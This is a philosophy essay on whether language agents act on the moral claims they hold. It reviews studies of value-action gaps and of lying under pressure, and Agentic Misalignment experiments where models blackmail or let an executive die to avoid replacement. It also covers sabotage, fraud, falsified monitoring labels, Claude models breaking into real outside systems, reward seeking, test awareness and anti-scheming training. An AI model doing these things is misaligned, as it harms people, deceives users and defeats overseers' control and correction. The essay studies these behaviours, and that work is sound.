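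In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about their moral opinions and their own behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. When asked about their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other fields. Ethicists and professors outside philosophy therefore differed by 41 points in opinion but only 8 points in reported behaviour. The other philosophers were less critical of eating meat than the ethicists, but slightly fewer of them reported eating it. Across a range of other behaviours, ethicists didn't behave noticeably better than their colleagues.

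These comparisons are rough. Someone who thinks it is bad to eat meat *regularly* can have a steak one evening without contradicting herself, and differences between groups don't show what any one professor would do if she changed her mind. But the comparisons make it hard to believe that ordinary moral judgment has an *L* close to 1, at least for acts that are pleasant, common and legal. Nearly everyone refrains from acts such as murder, but habit, fear of prison and having no wish to kill would explain much of that even if moral judgment had no effect.

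### How reliable a moral agent has to be

Psychopaths are a test case for how strong the link between judgment and action must be in a moral agent. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that their emotional deficit makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and therefore that they lack criminal responsibility. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker* (2011), Stephen Finlay replies that each stage of this argument is ambiguous, because their emotional deficit, their insensitivity to reasons and their moral judgments can each be understood in more than one way. Finlay thinks that if Shoemaker keeps to one meaning throughout, the psychological evidence counts against him.

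Insensitivity to moral reasons can mean two things, and the ambiguity matters most for language agents. A psychopath might be unable to recognise moral reasons, or he might recognise them and not be influenced by them. The experiments give some support to the second description and little to the first. Many people also find the second more frightening. The serial killer Ted Bundy seems monstrous partly because he apparently knew that what he did was wrong, and we don't usually excuse people who know an act is wrong and do it anyway.

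If we count such a person as a moral agent, then moral agency doesn't require a reliable link between moral belief and motivation. It would be enough to understand that an act is wrong and be able to refrain from it, as many psychopaths can when a policeman is watching. The sales agent's indifference to its own moral claim wouldn't stop it from being a moral agent, though it might be a very bad one. But it would still need to understand that an act is wrong, and someone who thinks it has no beliefs will deny that it does.

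Suppose instead that psychopaths aren't moral agents, because moral reasons can't move them. Then moral agency requires some link between moral judgment and motivation, but the standard can't be high. The people who flipped Batson's coin and took the better task anyway were moral agents, and so were the ethicists who ate beef. A standard that excluded the sales agent because it only sometimes acts on its moral judgments would exclude most of us too.

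A better requirement is that the agent's moral judgments *can* move it, in circumstances that it might reasonably meet. An ordinary person who cheats with the coin would have been fairer in front of a mirror, or if the stranger had been in the room, or if a friend had asked her how she decided. A thoroughgoing psychopath would act differently only if he might get caught, however vivid the wrongness was made to him. So a single figure for *L*, averaged over everything an agent does, can hide whether its judgments are able to move it. Imagine two sales agents that each score 0.1 in everyday use. When the company makes them reread their replies for honesty before sending them, the first still scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.9. The second agent has a moral judgment that it mostly fails to apply, as people often do, while the first agent's judgment has almost no effect even when it is checking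 for honesty.

A weak link between moral judgment and motivation is enough for moral agency but not nearly enough for trust. We let people whose judgments move them only weakly handle money and sell software because they also fear losing their jobs, want their colleagues' good opinion and have to keep dealing with their customers. A language agent may have none of these other reasons to behave well, so if its good conduct is to come from its moral judgments, they will have to motivate it more reliably than ours usually motivate us.

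## Whether language agents act on the moral claims they hold

Language models can usually tell right from wrong in a test, and researchers have compared what they say with what they do. The two can differ for several reasons. Suppose the sales agent tells a customer that an incompatible product is compatible. It may never have judged this lie wrong, even though its memory contains the general claim about deception. It may have judged the lie wrong but had no inclination against telling it. Or it may have had some inclination to be honest, but the goal of closing the sale outweighed it.

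A language agent that lies to make a sale may not judge the lie wrong, may judge it wrong but have no motive to avoid it, or may have a motive that is outweighed. Experiments can tell these cases apart. In the first, the agent won't condemn the lie when asked about it. In the second, it will condemn the lie but tell it even when an honest answer would serve it just as well. In the third, it will lie less often as the lie gets worse or the sale gets smaller. Internalists will say that the agent in the second case also lacks the judgment, but it still differs from an agent that doesn't call the lie wrong when asked.

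### Verdicts on written cases

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) was an early large survey. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable option, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than running him over, and 680 with no obvious answer, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They put each scenario in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the options, and sampled several answers to each form. They measured the strength of a model's preference for an action by the share of answers that favoured it.

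In Scherrer and colleagues' study of 28 models, most chose the sensible action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the hard ones. But in some clear cases, at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action. These cases often involved sport or games, such as taking a shortcut in a marathon when nobody is likely to notice. The study didn't separately ask whether the shortcut was cheating, so a model that chose it may not have recognized that it was wrong, or may have recognized this and preferred to win. The models also only chose between two written actions, which is very different from acting.

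Most later research has the same limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one ask for verdicts, 66 use a fixed set of cases, and only two let the model act in a situation that changes in response. Nearly all the cases also come with what they call "moral packaging", meaning that the writer of the case has already picked out the morally relevant facts. A sales agent has to pick out such facts itself, for instance by noticing in a long email about prices and delivery dates that the product doesn't support the customer's accounting system.

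Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from shaping one's behaviour to fit them, and think that current models are much better at the first. In their view, a model's understanding doesn't predict its conduct. If so, language models are closer to the externalist's picture than to the unconditional internalist's. They support their view by citing a few studies of failures in models. Their own survey is about how researchers run tests, so it can't show how much better models are at understanding moral reasons than at acting on them.

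The effect of presenting cases with their moral features already picked out is easier to measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the research group that Lazar and Kilov belong to, describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In one, which used standard vignettes, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert humans on four of five aspects of moral competence. In the other, the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Several models then did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying the relevant facts. These models could have agreed with every general claim about deception and still failed to see that a particular answer would deceive somebody. They lacked a judgment about the particular case, so the results don't show whether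 such a judgment would have motivated them.

A model can fail to apply its moral principles to a case even when the case is clearly a moral one. MINT Lab also reports a study by Nunes and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two psychological questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete wrongs. The models' answers were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their abstract values explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Nunes and colleagues ask in their title whether language models are "moral hypocrites", which seems the wrong term because a hypocrite acts against her verdicts, and these models only gave verdicts that didn't fit together. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites the study as one reason to doubt that good scores on moral tests imply stable moral beliefs. Another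 reason it cites is Simmons's finding that models adjust their moral justifications to suit whatever political identity the prompt mentions.

In one of the few studies of conduct, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) used a language model's moral knowledge to steer the choices of agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to MINT Lab, this reduced the agents' immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at their tasks. The study suggests a remedy that externalists would recognise, since the language model already had the moral knowledge, but it affected the agents' behaviour only because the researchers connected the two.

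### Words and deeds with nothing at stake

To find out whether a model acts on its stated views, researchers can ask about the same principle twice, once as a question of opinion and once as a choice in a situation. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, assembled 1,225 such pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second puts the model in the position of a summer camp counsellor choosing between an obstacle race and a team challenge. They designed the pairs so that only one principle was relevant and neither choice would help the character get something else he wanted. A mismatch therefore shouldn't be the result of another motive outweighing the moral one.

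The score is the proportion of pairs in which the two answers match, and guessing would give 0.50. These are the results for six of the 12 models, with the 500 pairs about ethical values shown separately.

| Model | Ethical values | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.51 | 0.49 |
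| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.50 | 0.54 |

GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, at 0.84, but a model could score almost as high even if its opinions had no influence on its choices. Suppose a model gives the decent answer to 90% of the questions about opinions and, independently, to 90% of those about actions. Its answers would match 82% of the time. Like the sales agent that was cautious about every tactic, it would behave well, but its reliability score *L* would be close to zero.

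To test whether models' stated views and choices of action influence each other, Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their stated opinions and non-moral values, then checked whether their choices followed. They also trained the choices and checked the opinions. The trained answers changed far more than the untrained ones, and many of the untrained answers moved in the wrong direction. In Smith's example, Jones stopped protesting once she changed her mind, but these models' choices often did not follow their new answers.

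The training rewarded a model for giving a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model may have learned the answer without changing its view of anything, so the results don't show that it had a new belief without a matching motive. In models that had not yet had chat training, Xu and colleagues found that the probabilities assigned to the options were nearly the same for opinions and actions, but so evenly spread across the options that the answers still often failed to match. They concluded that these models had no strong beliefs. After chat training, the probabilities for opinions and actions tended to move further apart, which they attributed to developers training opinions and actions separately.

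*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested whether seven language models chose actions that matched their stated values. It used 56 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including honesty, loyalty, wealth and social power, and placed each in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For each value and setting, a model rated its agreement with the value and separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% of the 7,392 cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other five models in between.

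Those percentages make the models look more alike than they were. Most values are ones that nearly everybody endorses, so the informative cases are those in which a model rejects a value. Shen and colleagues also report a score known as F1, which ignores the cases where both answers favour the value:

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

Here *b* is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value both times, and *m* is the number of conflicts. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.179 on average and had 1,421 conflicts, so *b* must be about 155. In 1,385 of the conflicts, it rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it. It therefore claimed to reject roughly 1,540 values and acted accordingly on about one in ten. The same calculation for two other models gives the following rough estimates.

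| Model | Acts against the value after rejecting it | Acts against the value after endorsing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10% | 1% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 7% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 13% | 0.52 |

The last column is the closest approximation to *L* that the published figures allow. GPT-3.5-turbo's stated views about a value made almost no difference to its choices, while Claude Sonnet 4's made a good deal of difference. GPT-3.5-turbo seems either to lack a motive to act on its judgments or to have stated opinions that were not judgments.

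Some of the conflicts in the other models are not failures. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious life, then chose to criticise members of its own religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. A person who cares about loyalty could easily do the same because she cares more about honesty. In another, a model rejected social power at work in India, then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and see that everyone kept to its deadlines. It may not have recognised ordinary management as an exercise of power. The choices were also hypothetical, because the models only chose between two descriptions.

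So far, there is little evidence that reasoning before answering makes models act more consistently in the way that a mirror made the people who flipped Batson's coin act more fairly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the distance between models' stated values and their responses was slightly larger when they reasoned first (0.1785) than when they answered at once (0.1685). When Xu and colleagues asked models to explain the belief behind a choice before making it, GPT-4's consistency score rose from 0.76 to 0.79, but ChatGLM3-6B's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. They noticed that models often gave a sensible explanation for the choice they went on to make, but that it did not agree with the opinion they had given before.

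MINT Lab describes a related study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models variations of the trolley problem. The models' reasoning before a decision tended to appeal to duties, whereas their explanations afterwards tended to appeal to consequences. If a model's reasons change depending on when it gives them, its explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. So when a sales agent writes "I must not deceive the customer" in its plan, we shouldn't assume that this reason guides its behaviour.

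### Lying under pressure

In all these tests, the model could do what it had said was right without giving anything up. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models under pressure. It is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is mistaken, not dishonest. The test elicits what a model believes, puts the model in a situation that encourages it to say something else, and checks whether it contradicts its own belief.

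MASK contains over 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure they apply. In some examples, the model is asked to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to make up statistics. Others test whether it will stand by a false statement it made earlier. One kind almost exactly matches the sales agent's situation. The system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. There is no need to ask what the model believes in that case, because the prompt contains the facts.

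On the MASK benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models of the time scored well on ordinary tests of truthfulness but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. So neither a lack of knowledge nor a general habit of saying false things can explain the lies.

MASK doesn't ask models whether it would be wrong to lie in these situations, but other research suggests that many would say so. According to MINT Lab, Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models dilemmas in which both options were defensible, and when truth conflicted with loyalty the models chose truth about 93% of the time. If the models in MASK had similar views, they mostly lied because an instruction overrode some inclination towards honesty. But this is an inference from one set of models to another. Another possibility is that a model might tell the truth in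 ordinary tests because its training made true answers most likely, and have no objection to lying when a prompt makes a lie more likely. One way to decide between these explanations is to test whether the same model lies less often as the lie becomes more harmful, while the pressure stays the same.

Ren and colleagues also made models more honest by intervening on their internal representations. This fits an externalist account, because the intervention gave the models no new argument against lying.

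### Harm in defence of a goal

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiments on conduct. Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of tasks at fictional companies. A blog post about the report by the programmer Simon Willison, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, gives the number of models as 16 and quotes an earlier version of the scenario, which Anthropic had given to Claude Opus 4. In that version, the model had access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In the later experiments, the man having the affair was a company executive, and models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him. The highest blackmail rate was 96%, according to VentureBeat.

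The text the models wrote while deciding matters more here than the rates. In one run, Grok 3 Beta described using the affair as leverage as "risky and unethical", then went ahead because of the threat to its existence and the lack of time. In some sense the model clearly judged the act to be wrong, since it applied the word "unethical" to the right act unprompted. It also weighed the wrongness, along with the risk, against what it would gain, which is how someone writes when a moral motive loses to a stronger one. Hare could still say that the model only meant that people call the act unethical, and a person who means that may count it against the act because other people's disapproval is inconvenient.

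A LawAI commentary on the experiments compares such transcripts with what lawyers call *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. It doesn't attribute real intentions to the models, but it claims that the best explanation of their actions refers to the threat and the incentives it created, so the actions were not innocent mistakes. If that is right, the models in such runs weren't ignorant of what they were doing, but we still don't know whether the wrongness of the act influenced them at all.

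When the researchers left out the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. But this doesn't show whether the threats had outweighed a moral motive against blackmail or the models had no such motive, because a model that didn't mind blackmail at all would also have had no reason to blackmail anyone once the threats were gone. A better test would be to offer an honest way of achieving the same end and see whether the model preferred it. The scenarios were designed to leave no such way open, so they couldn't test for that preference.

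Anthropic also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding commands to the models' instructions, such as "Do not jeopardize human safety", and others forbidding them to use people's private affairs as leverage. Since these were instructions and not memories, the models couldn't have failed to retrieve them. VentureBeat reports that the harmful behaviour became less common but didn't stop. The written rules therefore influenced what the models did without settling it, since other considerations could outweigh them. However, a command isn't quite the same as a moral claim, and a model might obey it without regarding the forbidden act as wrong.

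The models differed greatly. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let the executive die to avoid being replaced. According to LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Both faced the same scenario, so the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. The more natural interpretation is that the same consideration counted for much more with Claude Sonnet 3.7 than with DeepSeek-R1, though an internalist could say that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 really judged the killing wrong.

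### Weighing a goal against a harm

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) reports the experiments that best distinguish a moral motive that is outweighed from one that is missing. Jaipersaud and Creager tested a single older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts, made by pairing 14 goals with 18 harms. In each conflict, the model could keep its goal only by causing the harm. The harms ranged from short delays to a hundred deaths.

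They began by asking the model to compare the goals with each other, and the harms with each other. From these comparisons they calculated how important it took each goal to be, *G*, and how severe it took each harm to be, *H*. They then looked at how strongly the model leaned towards doing harm *j* to save goal *i*, which they call *D*, and found that a simple sum predicted it fairly well:

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

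The equation's first term is a constant. The model leaned more towards harm when the goal was more important and more towards refusing when the harm was more severe. The equation explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, while goals alone explained 23% and harms alone 30%. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm it was paired with added very little.

We should expect that pattern if the model's view of how bad an act is counts against the act but can be outweighed. A model with no motive to avoid harm would have leaned towards harm equally whether it meant a delay or a death. The pattern is also slightly disturbing, since most people think some acts are ruled out however much one cares about a goal. The fit is loose enough that the model could still have a few such limits, and the severity of a harm isn't the same as its wrongness. But of all the results on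 language models, this one most strongly supports the claim that they have weak moral motives rather than none.

Jaipersaud and Creager also asked whether the model does what it has chosen to do. They had it pick an option with a single letter, or inserted the letter themselves, and then asked it to act by calling one of two tools. After a letter that stood for the harm, it took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After a letter that stood for refusal, it did so 3.4% of the time. If *w* is the probability that the model chooses the harm, the probability that it carries out the harm is then roughly

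$$P(\text{harm}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

The difference between the two rates, 0.947, measures the link between choosing and acting in the same way that *L* measures the link between judging and acting. It is far higher than any comparable figure for moral opinions. Gibbard, who treats moral judgments as plans, could welcome this result, since the model nearly always acted on its plan in this experiment. On his view, the gap would lie earlier, between calling an act harmful and deciding against it. But the test was unusually easy, because the model acted immediately after choosing, with its choice still in the text and only two tools to pick from.

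The researchers then made the situations more realistic by giving the model 94 of the conflicts in fictional settings, and the results became harder to interpret. The model favoured the harm with a probability of 37.5% when it answered with a label. It did the harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. The goal and the harm were the same in each format. If the model was weighing one against the other, the weights depended on the format of the reply, and we don't expect a person's moral convictions to vary in that way. This is also a problem for people who build agents, because agents act by calling tools, and the model did the harm most often when it called one.

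Finally, they placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox where the model had to work over several turns. Harm was common when the prompt spelled out that only the harmful act would save the goal, at 45.3%. It fell to 25.4% when the model had to work this out from messages already open in front of it, and to 2.8% when it had to find the messages too. A rate of 2.8% looks like good conduct. But the rate is a product of two others:

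$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{reaches a decision})$$

In the last version, 84% of the runs ended without the model either doing the harm or refusing to. Of the 16% that reached a decision, more than one in six were harmful. So the model's low rate of harm came mostly from not reaching the moral decision. Similarly, a sales agent might rarely lie only because it rarely finds out that the product is incompatible, and a more capable version might lie much more often.

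### Training on reasons and training on conduct

These results involve models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since tried to correct the behaviour. Their attempts provide some evidence about what the models lacked. If the models had the right judgments but too little motive, training them directly on good conduct should help. If they hadn't properly understood why the conduct was wrong, teaching them the reasons should help more.

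Anthropic suspected that models had learned from science fiction how AI systems behave when someone threatens to turn them off. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company built new training data and added material explaining the principles behind good behaviour. The only figures come from Claw Times, a news site. In one set of training data, the AI system advises a person facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself. About 3 million tokens of this material improved the model's conduct as much as 85 million tokens of training on situations like those in the test. It also improved conduct on tests that the developers had kept separate. Training on documents about the model's character and values, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably, cut the harmful behaviour to less than a third. Claw Times also reports that Claude has since scored perfectly on the 2025 scenarios.

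This is a second-hand account of a company's research on its own models, so we should treat the figures with some caution. A perfect score on scenarios that have been public since 2025 is also weak evidence, since developers can train for them. The comparison between the two kinds of data is more interesting. Learning to give other people good advice is learning to make moral judgments, and the model's own conduct improved even though it never faced the temptation itself in that data. An internalist can say that better judgment seems to have brought better motivation. An externalist can answer that training on advice may have strengthened a general disposition to care about the people involved, and that this disposition connects the model's judgments to its conduct.

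The result also seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that training a model's opinions had poor and unpredictable effects on its choices. But they trained models to pick a different letter without giving reasons. In a further experiment, they trained models on a question together with automatically written situations that applied the same principle. Mistral-7B-Instruct's consistency was then 0.86, compared with 0.71 when they only repeated the question. Perhaps a model will act on a moral claim only if it comes with reasons or applications, which a bare sentence in a memory file lacks.

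Correcting one kind of bad conduct hasn't corrected the rest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes four further failures in leading models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels for monitoring other AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. These failures need not have a common cause. Helping with fraud suggests that a model either didn't recognize the wrong or gave it too little weight. A model that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on a moral judgment more forcefully than its developers wanted, in which case its failure isn't a lack of moral motivation.

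### Real systems

In 2025 Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour outside controlled simulations. A year later it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into computer systems that belonged to real outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. That incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

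These incidents differ from the blackmail scenarios because breaking into systems is often the assignment in a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent that mistook a company's server for part of the exercise could have believed that breaking into strangers' computers is wrong, been fully motivated by that belief, and still broken in. Its mistake would be about whose system it was, and the remedy would be better information or a more secure test environment.

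If the agent had seen signs that the system was real, such as live customer records, and carried on, the locksmith's excuse would no longer apply. An agent that never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission would have failed to make a judgment it had every opportunity to make. One that decided it had no permission and continued would be like Grok 3 Beta, which called its plan unethical and went ahead, except that it would have harmed real people.

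## Whether the moral claim is what moves the agent

Suppose the sales agent reads "deceiving the user is wrong", tells the customer that the product won't work with her accounting system, and loses the sale. We would expect this if a moral belief motivated the agent. But it might also tell her the truth because it takes the sentence as an order, because it is continuing the text as an honest salesman would, because honest answers scored well in training, or because it suspects that the customer is really a researcher.

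Smith's argument against externalism starts from the observation that a good person's motivation changes when her moral judgment does. With people, we have to wait for such a change of judgment or imagine one, but with a language agent we can edit the sentence that states the judgment, rerun the same conversation and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Other reasons for telling the truth

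An obedient agent is honest because someone with authority over it seems to want honesty. It resembles a shop assistant who never discusses a rival's prices because the staff handbook forbids it. If her manager lifted the rule, she would discuss them and feel she had done nothing wrong.

Imitation is harder to identify. In most training text where a salesman reminds himself that lying is wrong, he then tells the truth. An agent could do the same with no concern for the customer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses "moral mimicry" for a model that matches the patterns of moral talk without a stable organisation of moral concepts behind them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports one sign of mimicry, which is that models' scores on the Defining Issues Test, where GPT-4 had done so well, drop substantially when researchers change the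 language or the prompt. Someone who reasons from principles should reach much the same conclusions in English and Hindi.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model trained to predict text may do more than mimic it, because some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Likewise, a model that represents what makes acts wrong may find it easier to predict a moral argument. So the real alternative to a moral explanation is that the agent responds to the claim's wording rather than its meaning.

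An agent that seeks reward is honest because honest answers tended to score well in training. It would lie to a customer if it thought the grader was counting closed sales. An agent that is honest because it suspects a test may also be willing to lie to a real customer. Researchers' scenarios often have features that real conversations lack, such as a single damaging fact in plain view, and a model that has read about such experiments may recognise that it is in one.

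### Editing the sentence

We could run the sales conversation a thousand times in each of seven versions. The customer, the product notes and the task of closing the sale would stay the same, and the program would put the sentence we are testing straight into the prompt, so that the agent can't fail to retrieve it. We would count how often the agent falsely tells the customer that the product is compatible. The figures below are invented, and give the number of lies per hundred conversations for an agent that obeys and for one moved by the wrongness of lying. The "operator" is the company that runs the agent.

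| What the prompt contains | Obedient agent | Morally motivated agent |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence about deception | 40 | 40 |
| "Deceiving the user is wrong" | 12 | 10 |
| "Deceiving the user is not wrong" | 45 | 45 |
| "Company policy forbids deceiving users" | 8 | 25 |
| No sentence; the operator permits lying | 45 | 45 |
| "Deceiving the user is wrong"; the operator permits lying | 42 | 18 |
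| "Company policy forbids deceiving users"; the operator permits lying | 43 | 43 |

Adding, removing and negating the moral claim are the easiest edits to make, but they hardly distinguish an obedient agent from a morally motivated one. Both lie much less when the claim is present and slightly more when it is negated. Even with a thousand conversations per agent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 12% and 10% about 15% of the time. Rewording the claim as a policy separates the agents better. The obedient agent takes the policy more seriously than the moral claim because the policy is more plainly an order, while the morally motivated agent gives it only as much weight as a decent employee gives house rules.

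The biggest difference appears when the operator permits lying. We can measure how much of the claim's effect survives the permission:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{lie} \mid \text{permission}) - P(\text{lie} \mid \text{permission, claim})}{P(\text{lie}) - P(\text{lie} \mid \text{claim})}$$

For the obedient agent, the claim prevents 28 lies per hundred before the permission and 3 after it, so *S* is 3/28, or about 0.11. For the morally motivated agent, *S* is 27/30, or 0.90. Company policy's effect on the same agent mostly disappears after the permission (2/15, or 0.13), as it should, since a company can suspend its own policy.

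A high *S* could still come from obedience to someone other than the operator. A boy who won't hit his sister even though the babysitter allows it may be obeying his mother. Similarly, an agent that ignores the operator's permission may be following its developer, which usually outranks the operator. So the permission should sometimes come from the developer too.

Permission from the customer should work differently. Suppose she trains sales staff and asks the agent to play a dishonest salesman so that she can practise spotting lies. If the agent then tells her falsely that the product is compatible, it isn't deceiving her. An agent that cares about not deceiving people would play along, while one that obeys a rule against false statements might refuse until the company waived the rule.

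Other patterns would fit the other explanations. A crude imitator that reacts to the words "deceiving" and "wrong" would lie about as rarely with the negated claim as with the original. A reward seeker would respond most to changes in the description of who will grade the conversation, and for what. An agent that suspects a test might lie in two of a hundred conversations whatever the prompt contained, but an agent that training had made thoroughly honest might do the same. A flat result therefore shows only that the stored sentence doesn't affect how often the agent lies.

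Editing the agent's file may not change its moral judgment, so we also need to find out what it judges in each version. In a copy of every conversation, we should ask the agent whether it would be wrong to tell this customer that the product is compatible. If the agent still says the lie would be wrong after we negate the sentence in its file, and still tells the truth, its behavior followed its judgment rather than the file.

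Suppose the agent's verdict on a lie and its conduct change together in every version, and permission to lie changes neither. An internalist would predict this result, but an externalist could explain it by a desire to do right that came from training. To test that explanation, the externalist would want to keep the sentence the same and remove the desire, perhaps by retraining the model. If the agent still condemned the lie but told it as readily as any other sentence, the externalist would conclude that the judgment had never been enough to motivate the agent by itself. The internalist would have to reply that the retraining had also destroyed the judgment, leaving only the ability to describe lies as wrong. To support that reply, the internalist would need to find something else the agent could no longer do, such as recognise an unfamiliar kind of deception.

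### Rules that nobody can waive

The permission test comes from developmental psychology. Since the 1970s Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have argued that young children distinguish morality from convention. According to *Questioning origins*, Turiel concluded that people treat moral rules as universal and independent of authority, and conventions as local and dependent on custom or authority. Blair's studies of psychopaths drew on this work. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three think that a teacher can permit talking in class but not hitting, and they behave accordingly. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a convention.

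People do not always distinguish sharply between moral norms and other norms. In *No Fair!*, most four-year-olds said an act would still not be okay even if the teacher allowed it, whether it broke a moral rule (70%), a norm of equal shares (68%) or a convention (64%), and the differences were not significant. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* studied older participants and found systematic differences between kinds of norm, but no sharp divide between moral and social ones. Participants saw norms against harm as the most internalised.

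In a study by Kelly and colleagues, people condemned the officer of a modern oil tanker for harshly beating a sailor who fell asleep on watch, but were more lenient towards an officer who did the same on a sailing ship in the 1600s, when such punishment was customary. People therefore seem to think that whether a beating is wrong depends on custom. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* replies that they may be excusing the earlier officer, who acted in good faith by the standards of his time, without thinking that the beating was right. Confusing blame with wrongness could also spoil the experiment on the sales agent. If the operator permits a lie, the agent may reasonably think that it deserves less of the blame, so we should ask it whether the lie is wrong, not whether it is to blame.

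Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked inside 14 small open models for Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. They had the models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and searched for the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose output tips the answer towards "justified" or "wrong". They then compared moral phrases with matched phrases about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study had checked which standard each phrase involved.

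The models used the same heads to judge moral wrongs, such as theft, and breaches of other norms, such as a rude remark. The heads' share of the total effect on moral phrases, divided by their share on the other normative phrases, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. But the models distinguished moral standards from others. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete "is a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models the researchers tested further, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less.

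These models therefore have the distinction that a Turiel test requires, but the experiment didn't test whether permission to steal would change their verdicts. A model could classify theft as a moral matter and still treat it as acceptable once a boss had approved it. And since the models only completed phrases, we don't know how their verdicts would have affected their actions.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to the editing experiment, because it measures whether agents comply with a rule as its wording and the surrounding authority change. The wording ranged from "must" through "should" and "recommend" to a plain statement of information. These changes made no difference to compliance in GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4, while Grok and DeepSeek showed the largest gap between directives and plain information. When a manager claimed to authorise an exemption, or the board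 ordered cost cuts, compliance fell sharply in every model.

At first these agents look like the obedient one in the table. How bad that is depends on the rule. Any sensible employee would drop a rule about expense forms if a manager said to. But rules backed by fines, as these were, usually come from outside the company, and a manager's word shouldn't lift them. The order to cut costs makes breaking the rule more attractive without permitting it, so a collapse in compliance there suggests that a weak motive, moral or not, was outweighed. To find out whether any of these agents had a specifically moral motive, we would need to have the same manager waive two rules, one that protects only the company and one that protects a customer.

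### Training a model to reason from a written norm

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied how to reduce scheming, the hidden pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason explicitly from a written specification before it acts. The specification forbade covert actions and strategic deception. As a proxy for scheming, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They tested the trained models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, designed to be very different from the training.

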